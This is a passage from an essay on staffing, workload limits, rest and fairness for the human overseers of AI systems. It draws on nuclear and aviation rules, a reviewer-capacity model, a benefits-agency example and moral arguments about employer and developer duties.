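Other scholars doubt that we can learn much about AI from nuclear comparisons. They object that AI is a general-purpose technology with private developers and an uncertain future. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties rather than power plants. Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because we learn something by finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This justifies making the comparison,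 but each rule still has to be tested separately for AI.

### Testing the analogy rule by rule

Of the control-room rules, limits on working hours transfer best to AI oversight, because a reviewer of job applications needs as much sleep as a reactor operator. The harm a tired person can do varies between industries, and that affects which jobs deserve a legal limit.

A control room has a bounded task, so the NRC knows roughly what its staff will have to do and can require four licensed people for one reactor. A general-purpose AI agent might spend the morning renaming files and the afternoon changing a payment system, so a fixed ratio such as one person per ten agents would mean little. A workload limit can still work if it is based on time, for example by requiring that overseers be busy for no more than 70% of each hour.

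Nuclear operators also train for a known list of 27 operations and faults. Nobody could write a complete list for an AI system that gives different answers to similar questions. It would still be worth training overseers to catch a short list of common errors, but the case for unpredictable exercises, like those that helped pilots in Landman's experiment, is stronger because overseers will also face unfamiliar failures.

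Some failures are visible only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues describe software that scores recorded job interviews and may underrate applicants whose accents it transcribes badly. A hiring manager who reviews one applicant at a time might never notice, because each low score looks plausible. Finding the problem requires comparing scores across groups of applicants. The staffing floor should therefore include a post for reviewing results across many cases, as well as the people who review individual cases.

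AI systems change much faster than reactors. If a provider updates its model every month, an overseer who takes an annual test could work with eleven newer versions before the next test. Performance can also drift without an update, as the cases a system receives become less like those in its training data. This makes recurrent qualification more important, but a fixed schedule is not enough. Overseers should also requalify after any change that could alter the kinds of errors they see, much as Chinese rules require new training when a taxi's automated driving functions change.

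Licences are harder to transfer to AI oversight. A single national licence for "AI overseers" would have to cover X-rays, job applications and computer code, so it could test little beyond general knowledge of AI. A better approach is to test overseers on the work itself and add the relevant AI skills to existing professional licences.

Even a licensed professional may not be available when oversight is needed. According to Michigan Law, Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues in a later paper that clinicians expected to oversee medical AI are often unavailable, ineffective or both. He concludes that medicine will need other arrangements.

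The problem is worse for small deployers. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, which could be the entire staff of a clinic or a small software firm. A staffing floor at every site is therefore unrealistic for them, but they can run the system only while a qualified person is at work, or share overseers with other organizations. Twenty firms that each need an overseer 5% of the time could in principle share one post, although requests would sometimes overlap and a shared overseer would know less about each firm.

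Many people who use AI systems also oversee them, as pilots do with the autopilot. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill. The difference is that an airline builds the pilot's job around both roles, whereas a programmer usually has to fit oversight around a deadline. A workload limit for people in both roles must count all their work. Ten approvals an hour might be easy for a full-time reviewer but too many for someone who is also writing a report.

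Users also want the task finished, which gives them a reason to approve the AI's actions. This strengthens the case for a second reviewer with no stake in the deadline when an action would be hard to reverse.

Finally, AI oversight has no equivalent of the NRC, whose specialists can examine each company's staffing plan. This weakens the case for performance-based rules, at least for small deployers. An authority responsible for thousands of them could check a simple number, such as the maximum cases per hour in a provider's instructions, more easily than a staffing plan. Large deployers of dangerous systems are few enough for an authority to review their plans one by one.

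*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, supports looking at the whole system of people and technology rather than only at individual components. This is also the best reason not to copy any one of these rules alone, because a qualified overseer with more cases than they can review is no safer than an unqualified one with plenty of time.

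### Can hiring keep up with output?

Even a well-designed staffing rule could fail if AI systems produce work faster than organizations can train people to check it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition for real review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that need review, *L* the time each takes and *C* the reviewing time available. If *V* × *L* grows by a fixed percentage each year while the organization adds a fixed number of reviewers, the work must eventually exceed the team's capacity.

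Suppose a company needs 10 reviewers today, employs 15 and hires two more each year. Its work grows by 30% a year. The team falls behind when

10 × 1.3^*t* > 15 + 2*t*

where *t* is the number of years from now. The table shows how long that takes, and what happens if the company starts with twice as many reviewers or halves the growth of the work.

| | Reviewers at the start | Annual growth in work | Time until the team falls behind |
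|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 15 | 30% | 2 years 9 months |
| Twice the team | 30 | 30% | 5 years 4 months |
| Half the growth | 15 | 15% | 8 years 2 months |

Fifteen extra salaries buy the company about two and a half years. Halving the growth rate buys more than twice as much time.

There is evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners' experience didn't fully make up for the lost time.

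The growth assumption is less secure. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting, but one month is too short to establish a trend. Naito's model also hasn't been tested against any institution's records, and he limits the argument to fields such as patents and academic publishing, where anyone can submit work. A hospital that uses AI to read its own patients' scans, by contrast, has a natural limit on its caseload.

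Linear hiring is also an assumption. A company that earns money from each decision could hire in proportion to its output, so that its reviewers kept up. Training them quickly enough would be difficult, since a company can double the number of its agents in a day, and the company would also have to be willing to keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organization's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves, and notes that cost or negligence can lead it to leave capacity unused.

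Instead of hiring more reviewers, a company could refer fewer cases to them, but a single reduction only delays the problem. If work grows by 30% a year, halving the share of cases referred offsets about 2.6 years of growth. The company would have to keep cutting that share, and would eventually let through cases that need a person.

A random sample can measure how often the system is wrong, and it does not have to grow with the number of decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%, whether the system makes 10,000 decisions or a million. But the sample would catch only about 20 of the 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, so it does little for the people affected by them. Sampling is therefore suitable when the organization can find and correct the remaining errors later, but not when each error could do lasting harm.

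Software can filter far more cases than people can, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Naito correctly objects that somebody must then verify the filter, but they can do this by sampling, so the checking doesn't have to grow with the output. His stronger objection is that better accuracy can encourage more use. If errors per decision halve while decisions triple, total errors rise by half.

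The last option is to cap output. Naito proposes a fixed limit on reviewing hours, with unfinished cases carried over to the next period. This protects the reviewers' time per case, but the backlog grows without limit if cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can finish them. A patent office can't easily turn applicants away, but a company can run fewer of its own agents, so the cap should work better there than in the fields Naito studied.

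A stop rule, like a cap, lets output grow only as fast as the number of qualified reviewers, so the company can't fall behind on reviews. The most sensible combination is to let software handle routine cases, check a sample of its work to measure errors, and apply the stop rule to the cases that still need a person.

### A worked example: reviewing benefit decisions

In this hypothetical example, a public agency uses an AI system to decide claims for disability benefits. The system can approve a claim by itself, but a person must confirm every refusal or reduction. The system proposes 230 refusals or reductions a day, and each takes ten minutes to review properly. The illustrative rules below borrow from existing regimes, but nobody has tested the numbers for this job.

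| | Illustrative rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10 reviewers, 1 spare reviewer and 1 supervisor with no cases | The spare operator at nuclear plants and the supervisor in air traffic control |
| Cover | About 15 qualified people for the 12 posts | Relief staffing at nuclear plants |
| Workload | At most 4 cases an hour and 24 a day | The 70% limit on controllers' working time in Europe |
| Breaks | 10 minutes away from the queue after each hour | Controllers' time on position and the vigilance experiments |
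| Hours | 8-hour days with at least 11 hours off between them | EU working-time law |
| Requalification | A test without AI every six months and after any major change to the system | Airline pilots' checks and Chinese rules for remote taxi officers |
| Planted errors | One case a day for each reviewer | Proposals for overseeing AI agents |
| Stop rule | At most 23 real cases a day for each reviewer on duty, and none without a supervisor | Cuts in air traffic when controllers are missing |
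| Outside check | An inspector reviews 400 confirmed decisions a year and can suspend the system | The NRC's powers over nuclear plants |

Four ten-minute cases keep a reviewer busy for 40 minutes of each hour, or 67% of the time. Six hours at that rate make 24 cases. Breaks take another hour, and the reviewer spends the last hour of the day deciding claims without AI, to keep the skill alive. One of the 24 cases is a planted error, which leaves 23 real ones:

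230 cases ÷ 23 per reviewer = 10 reviewers

12 posts × 2,080 hours a year ÷ 1,660 hours per person ≈ 15 people

The 15 people work about 24,900 hours a year and review about 59,800 cases, so each ten-minute review requires roughly 25 minutes of paid time. An agency that plans for only the ten minutes will be badly short of staff.

Each reviewer would see about 100 planted errors between tests, which is enough to identify a serious problem but not to rank colleagues.

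If only seven reviewers come to work and the spare is among them, the system may send them 161 cases, and the other 69 wait. Delay is where a benefits agency differs most from an airport, because a delayed passenger usually still arrives, while a claimant without money may miss the rent. The agency should therefore keep paying existing benefits until a person has confirmed a reduction. For new claims, it should set a deadline after which it must bring in ordinary caseworkers or make a provisional payment. Without these measures, the stop rule would protect reviewers by shifting the harm from the staff shortage onto claimants.

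Managers could also evade the rule by relabelling refusals, for instance as requests for more information that few claimants can supply. To prevent this, the rule should cover any outcome that leaves a claimant with less than they asked for, including a claim that lapses. The supervisor should also compare outcomes across groups of claimants each month.

The limit of four cases an hour is the most important number to test. The agency could randomly assign reviewers to three, four or five cases an hour for a few months and compare how many planted errors they catch. If they do as well at five as at three, eight reviewers could handle the work instead of ten. If they do well only at three, the agency needs 14 reviewers or an AI system that proposes fewer refusals.

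## Whether employers owe AI overseers the same guarantees

The benefits agency in the last example would employ 15 people for work that five could appear to do, if they reviewed cases for eight hours a day without a break. Its managers may ask why they should pay for the other ten. The law gives only part of an answer, since Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires competence, training, authority and support without any numbers. A moral argument for stronger guarantees runs as follows:

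1. People have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it.
2. Overseers can't reliably detect and stop errors without enough time, rest, skill and help from colleagues.
3. The employer controls these conditions and benefits from assigning the job.
4. The employer must therefore provide them, or stop relying on the overseer.

If overseers can't catch errors, they have no duty to catch them, but it doesn't follow that anyone else must act. That conclusion needs the further premise that whoever assigns a protective task must make it possible. Given that premise, for as long as employers rely on AI overseers, they owe them the same kinds of guarantees that control-room staff receive, in amounts that depend on the job.

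### Does inability cancel a duty or only excuse a failure?

Most moral philosophers accept some version of "ought implies can", an idea that goes back at least to Kant. It is less clear whether other people accept it. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments in which participants repeatedly said that people had obligations they couldn't fulfil. In one story, Walter promises to collect a friend from the airport, then has a car accident and can't go. Most participants answered that Walter was obligated to go but unable to.

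Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that participants were only summarizing the story, in which a promise comes first and an accident second. With the original wording, 88% of their participants also chose "obligated, but not able". With new wording, 5% chose "obligated, even if unable" and 88% chose "not obligated, because unable". Each version had only about 40 participants, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

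Another of the stories is closer to an overseer's job. A lone lifeguard sees two people drowning so far apart that she can save only one. Of 42 participants, 79% said she had no obligation to save both. Several of the others wrote that she should at least try.

Like a lifeguard who can reach any one swimmer but not all of them, an overseer with 500 requests a day can check any one request but not all. After an accident, an investigator will look at the request that did the damage and find, correctly, that the overseer could have read it in three minutes. A fair investigator would instead ask whether anyone could have handled the whole load.

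Surveys can't settle whether a moral principle is correct. However, participants in both sets of experiments mostly declined to blame people for what they couldn't do, so on either view it is wrong to punish an overseer for missing what nobody in that position could have caught. The two views differ more over what the overseer should do next. An overloaded reviewer more plausibly keeps a smaller duty to check the riskiest requests first and tell a manager that the rest are going unread, since with no duty at all the reviewer could approve everything with a clear conscience.

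People get less sympathy when they cause their own inability. Kurthy and colleagues discuss an experiment by Chituc and colleagues in which Adams promises to meet a friend for lunch at noon, changes his mind and stays at home until it is too late to get there on time. Sixty percent of participants said that he still ought to be there at noon. Kurthy and colleagues doubt that everyone took the question literally, but the judgement seems sound. An overseer who comes to work drunk can't plead inability, and neither can an employer that had too few reviewers for a system it chose to switch on.

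A bigger problem for the argument is that most overseers aren't strictly unable to do the job. A reviewer whose catch rate falls from 90% to 70% during a shift could still have caught any particular error. "Ought implies can" rules out only demands that are impossible to meet, so the argument needs a weaker principle of fairness, under which employers shouldn't hold people to a standard that competent, willing people would usually fail to meet in the same conditions. An employer can test whether a standard is fair by giving several qualified reviewers the same workload and planted errors. If most of them miss an error, the conditions are probably at fault.

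### Which conditions an employer can secure

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The table adds what an employer can do about each.

| Condition | What it means | What the employer can do | What the employer can't secure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what the system does, or its effects | Give authority to stop the system, and time to use it | A stop control that works |
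| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognize a risk and choose a response | Hire people who know the field, train them and limit their workload | Outputs that a person can understand |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action, stay attentive and follow through | Provide rest, breaks and a job that isn't too dull | Sleep at home and good health |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Remove targets that reward approval, and penalties for overriding | The overseer's private motives |

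An employer can influence all four conditions but can't guarantee any of them on its own. According to Sterz and colleagues, training can help with every condition, exhaustion damages all except causal power, and time pressure damages causal power and epistemic access. They derived these links from earlier research and their own reasoning, and acknowledge that some still need testing.

Good intentions are the hardest condition to secure, and employers often weaken them. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, an HR manager must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties can conflict, because correcting the unfairness may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to write a report after every override may also let a doubtful output stand. The employer could remove that incentive by requiring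 reports on a random sample of approvals as well.

Faas and colleagues concede that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions, though a more satisfying job could make good intentions more likely. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a crash than those who had one. Although these were feelings rather than measured performance, an employer that wants overseers to take responsibility should give them meaningful choices.

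The four conditions describe a single person, so they give little direct guidance about colleagues. Gaube et al. partly address this by dividing the oversight of hiring software among three roles. A hiring manager judges whether the software suits each applicant, a technician monitors its overall performance, and a compliance officer assesses reported fairness problems. Rest and training can't make up for an unfilled role, so an employer that appoints only the hiring manager shouldn't count on that person to catch bias against whole groups.

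Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions in the table are together enough to make someone morally responsible. A lack of time, information or sleep may therefore make an overseer both ineffective and blameless. Blame makes most sense for an overseer who had the power, knowledge and self-control to act but didn't care enough to do so.

### Why the employer has to make the task possible

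*Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) supplies the argument's missing premise. It starts from the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of a task responsibility, a duty to see to it that something happens. This duty includes checking from time to time that the process is working, and changing it if it isn't. A meta-task responsibility is a duty to see to it that the conditions for a task are in place, including the knowledge, freedom and capacity of the person who has to do it.

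The best reason to think employers owe AI overseers adequate staffing, rest and training is that employers were already responsible for safety before they hired the overseers. A hospital, for example, must keep its patients safe. If it tells one nurse to watch 40 patients in separate rooms on screens, it hasn't passed that responsibility to the nurse, because nobody could carry it out under those conditions.

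Sattlegger and colleagues apply their framework to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government used a self-learning system to flag applications for possible fraud and wrongly made families repay tens of thousands of euros over mistakes as small as a missing signature. Officials who use such an opaque system depend on it for the knowledge they would need to challenge it. Telling them to be more careful achieves little if they have no independent information about the family, so the employer has to provide that information or stop asking them to confirm the result.

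Employers have strong control over rosters, queues, targets and training, but much less over what happens at home. They can offer 11 hours between shifts and still get an overseer who was up all night with a baby. This limits their duty to keep overseers rested but doesn't remove it. They can let overseers declare themselves too tired to work, as nuclear plants do, and have replacements available.

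What an employer owes its AI overseers depends more on how much control it has than on how much it benefits. A charity that loses money on an AI advice line puts its callers at the same risk as a profitable company would. Benefit does strengthen the case for fairness to the overseer, because an employer that saves money through thin staffing shouldn't make the overseer bear the resulting stress or blame.

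Overseers have a meta-task responsibility too. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven applies the idea to the users of computer systems as well as to the professionals who build them. An overseer who knows that the queue is unmanageable should say so. But this responsibility can't replace the employer's duty, because only the employer can hire another reviewer, and an overseer who fears dismissal may stay quiet.

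### The moral crumple zone

When an employer relies on an overseer who has little control, the overseer may take the blame for the whole system's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

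One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, yet it too wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Management had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

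American news reports on the crash of Air France 447 focused on the pilots. They gave less attention to icing in the speed probes, which Airbus already knew about. It had begun to replace the probes, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish argues that certification rules encourage this focus on pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot is left to blame.

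Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it hadn't, so they repeated the treatment. Reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry and because the technicians couldn't have seen the fault.

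This comparison suggests that people who approve an AI agent's actions are badly exposed to blame. If an agent deletes a company's records, the damage is immediately obvious, and a log records who clicked "approve". The log probably won't record that the same person had 300 other requests that day. An employer could correct this by storing with each approval the length of the queue, the number of reviewers on duty and the hours the reviewer had already worked.

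Overseers can still be at fault under Elish's idea. The Tempe overseer, the only person prosecuted for that crash, was streaming a television show at the time. Elish studied a few well-known accidents, mostly through American press coverage, so the article shows that unfair blame occurs but not how often.

Real guarantees give the overseer a fair chance to prevent harm, so the overseer can reasonably be held responsible for carelessness. If the guarantees exist only on paper, they make the overseer look guiltier, because the employer can produce a training certificate and a roster. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly argues that, under the AI Act, outsiders can see that a company assigned and trained someone, but this is a poor guide to whether the oversight works. It cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for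 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, which proof of their qualifications would not have revealed.

### Protecting the public and being fair to the overseer

One reason for the guarantees is to protect the people the AI system affects, such as benefit claimants or patients. A separate reason is to protect the overseer from ill health and unfair blame. Researchers have paid more attention to results than to overseers, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026).

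In most jobs, protecting the overseer and protecting the public are reasons for the same measures. Rest, for example, helps both. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions may erode an overseer's motivation and attention. But the two reasons can also support different measures.

Suppose a monitoring program blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous commands from an AI agent, and a company also makes one person sign off 500 commands a day. The person adds almost nothing to safety, so the public would lose little if that person were exhausted. But the job is unhealthy, and it gives the company someone to blame if a dangerous command gets through and does damage. Fairness requires the company to change or abolish the job, even though this would barely reduce harm to the public.

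An overseer can have decent working conditions, including six-hour days, long breaks and a written promise of no blame for honest mistakes, and still be useless as a safeguard because they have no power to stop the system.

Whether a guarantee protects the overseer or the public affects who can give it up. An overseer who wants extra pay might reasonably agree to a longer week, within the limits of labour law, because part of the risk is theirs to accept. But they can't accept the risk on behalf of a patient whose scan they will read in the eleventh hour of a shift. The distinction also affects how strict each rule should be. A staffing floor exists mainly to protect the public, so it can vary with the harm the system could do. Basic rest and protection from unfair blame should apply even when the system only sorts holiday photographs.

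### When oversight costs more than it saves

Employers can object that full guarantees may cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose an AI system makes 100 harmful errors a year, each costing a customer $2,000. Staffing one oversight post around the clock takes 5.3 people, who at $70,000 each cost $371,000 a year. Even perfect oversight would prevent only $200,000 of harm a year.

If these figures are right, the employer shouldn't create the post. But they don't justify filling it with two exhausted people, who would also cost money and would catch fewer errors. The employer could run the system only during office hours, check a sample of its decisions, or do without an overseer if 100 errors a year are acceptable. It should also be wary of its own estimate, because it pays the wages while customers suffer from the errors, and some harms, such as losing a home, are hard to price.

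The objection is harder to answer when oversight is imperfect but worthwhile. Suppose a part-time overseer costs $35,000 and catches 30 of the 100 errors, saving customers $60,000. If the employer had to choose between full guarantees and no overseer, it might cut the job, leaving customers worse off.

The argument's conclusion therefore needs to change. An employer relies on an overseer when it assumes the overseer will catch a certain share of errors, and it should assume no larger share than it has measured. It can keep the part-time overseer if it accepts responsibility for the 70 errors the overseer misses, decides whether the system is acceptable with those errors, and doesn't blame the overseer for them. The overseer still needs proper breaks and reasonable hours, but not a crew as large as a nuclear control room's.

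### Could guarantees make bad systems look respectable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that most research contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. Police in London believed about three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system as were correct. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

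Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm by reassuring the public about systems that governments shouldn't be using and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose them to the staff who operate them. When a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. On this view, better rest and staffing for overseers would reassure the public more without making such systems acceptable.

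Much of this critique supports the argument for guarantees, because an employer that can't make oversight work must stop relying on it. Green proposes that a public agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A rule on guarantees could likewise require an employer to show what its overseers catch under the planned workload before counting them as a safeguard.

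The evidence also doesn't rule out better oversight. Many of the studies Green cites tested people using an algorithm's advice to make decisions, not trained overseers with a capped workload and regular tests. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open question and mentions that asking people to make their own decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion can help.

Better working conditions can't answer one part of the critique. Green argues that facial recognition by police would be unjust even if it were accurate and well supervised, and that effective oversight would make it harder to oppose. Someone who accepts this argument should want a ban, because guarantees for overseers can improve the oversight of a system without justifying its use.

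### Automated monitors, small firms and professionals

Some employers would rather spend the money on a safer AI system or an automated monitor, and they may well be right. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added very little to what the classifier caught. Results like these suggest that an employer who can afford only one would protect the public better by choosing the monitor, at least over untrained users.

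An employer that buys an automated monitor can spend less on people, provided that it also expects less of them. A company does not meet this condition if it installs the monitor, cuts its reviewers from five to one and still tells customers that a human checks every action. It should either use the monitor alone for those actions and say so, or give the remaining reviewer a job that one person can do, such as examining the cases the monitor flags as doubtful.

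Small firms object that many of them can't staff a post around the clock, and that a rule requiring it would leave the market to large companies. A firm might also argue from "ought implies can" that it has no duty to provide what it can't afford. But the employer's duty is to provide the conditions or stop relying on the overseer, and nearly every firm can do the latter. Like Adams, who could have left for lunch on time, the firm controls the choice that creates the problem. It can run the system part-time, share overseers, or use AI only for decisions that are easy to reverse.

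Doctors, lawyers and senior programmers may object that they can manage their own workload. They know which cases are difficult, and a fixed cap would make them spend as long on a simple case as on a complicated one. Autonomy also tends to make work more satisfying, so a strict cap could weaken the motivation that good oversight requires.

The objection is convincing about pace within a shift, but less so about total workload. Professionals can manage their workload only if they can refuse part of it, and many can't. People are also poor judges of their own alertness. Several regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed hadn't noticed that they had stopped checking. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers are professionals too, and they aren't allowed to decide for themselves how long to stay on duty. A sensible compromise is for the employer to set a maximum workload that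 professionals may lower but not raise, and to let them divide their time between cases within that limit.

### When no affordable staffing is enough

Sometimes an employer can't hire enough qualified people at any realistic wage. An employer with a long beach and only one lifeguard applicant can't demand that she save everyone, but it can close most of the beach to swimmers. An employer can likewise narrow what its AI system does until the available overseers can cope, for example by limiting an agent to a copy of the company's data.

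If the system's use can't be narrowed and it isn't safe enough without oversight, the employer should not use it unless doing without it would be worse for the people it affects. Suppose a rural hospital misses 20 strokes a year without AI, 12 with AI and one overworked doctor checking the results, and 8 with AI and a full team, which it can't recruit. Switching off the AI would protect the hospital's reputation but lead to 8 more missed strokes a year.

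The hospital should use the AI and be honest about the 12. It shouldn't tell patients or regulators that a doctor reliably checks every scan. It should measure what the doctor catches, share specialists with other hospitals if it can, and keep trying to recruit. It also owes the doctor protection from blame for errors that the workload made likely, and enough rest to stay healthy, even if the AI then reads some scans alone. A hospital that could afford the full team but chose to save the money couldn't use this defence.

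### Does the developer share the duty?

Meta-task responsibility applies to a system's designers as well as to its users' employers. Sattlegger and colleagues, drawing on van den Hoven's earlier work, argue that designers must not make it impossible for users to meet their obligations. A developer that sells a system with a broken stop button or an unreadable display has failed in this duty, and employers cannot make up for that failure by providing more rest or staff.

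Design also affects what overseers notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that technology can encourage some actions and discourage others, and gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ranking results. An approval screen that puts a large "approve" button above a long, collapsed block of code has a similar influence. The developer chose that layout, and an employer may be unable to change it.

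The developer can also test how long a proper check takes, how many checks people can do before they start to miss errors, and which errors the system makes most often. It should share these results with the employer and warn it when an update changes them. Without them, a clinic or small firm would have to guess its own workload limit. The employer knows who worked last night and how many people are off sick, so rest and cover remain its job.

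Employers and developers who share a duty in this way can each be fully responsible for it. According to Sterz and colleagues, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each has the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce it. A bad display therefore doesn't excuse an employer for an unmanageable queue, nor does the queue excuse the developer for the display. A company that both develops an AI system and employs its overseers, as Waymo does, has both duties.

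Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply in December 2027, contracts are the main way to settle this for the systems the Act will cover. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that if anything determines whether a human fallback is real before then, it will be contracts alone. An employer with enough bargaining power could require the developer to state a maximum number of checks per hour and provide the tests that support it. A small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which is a good reason for developers to publish the figure.
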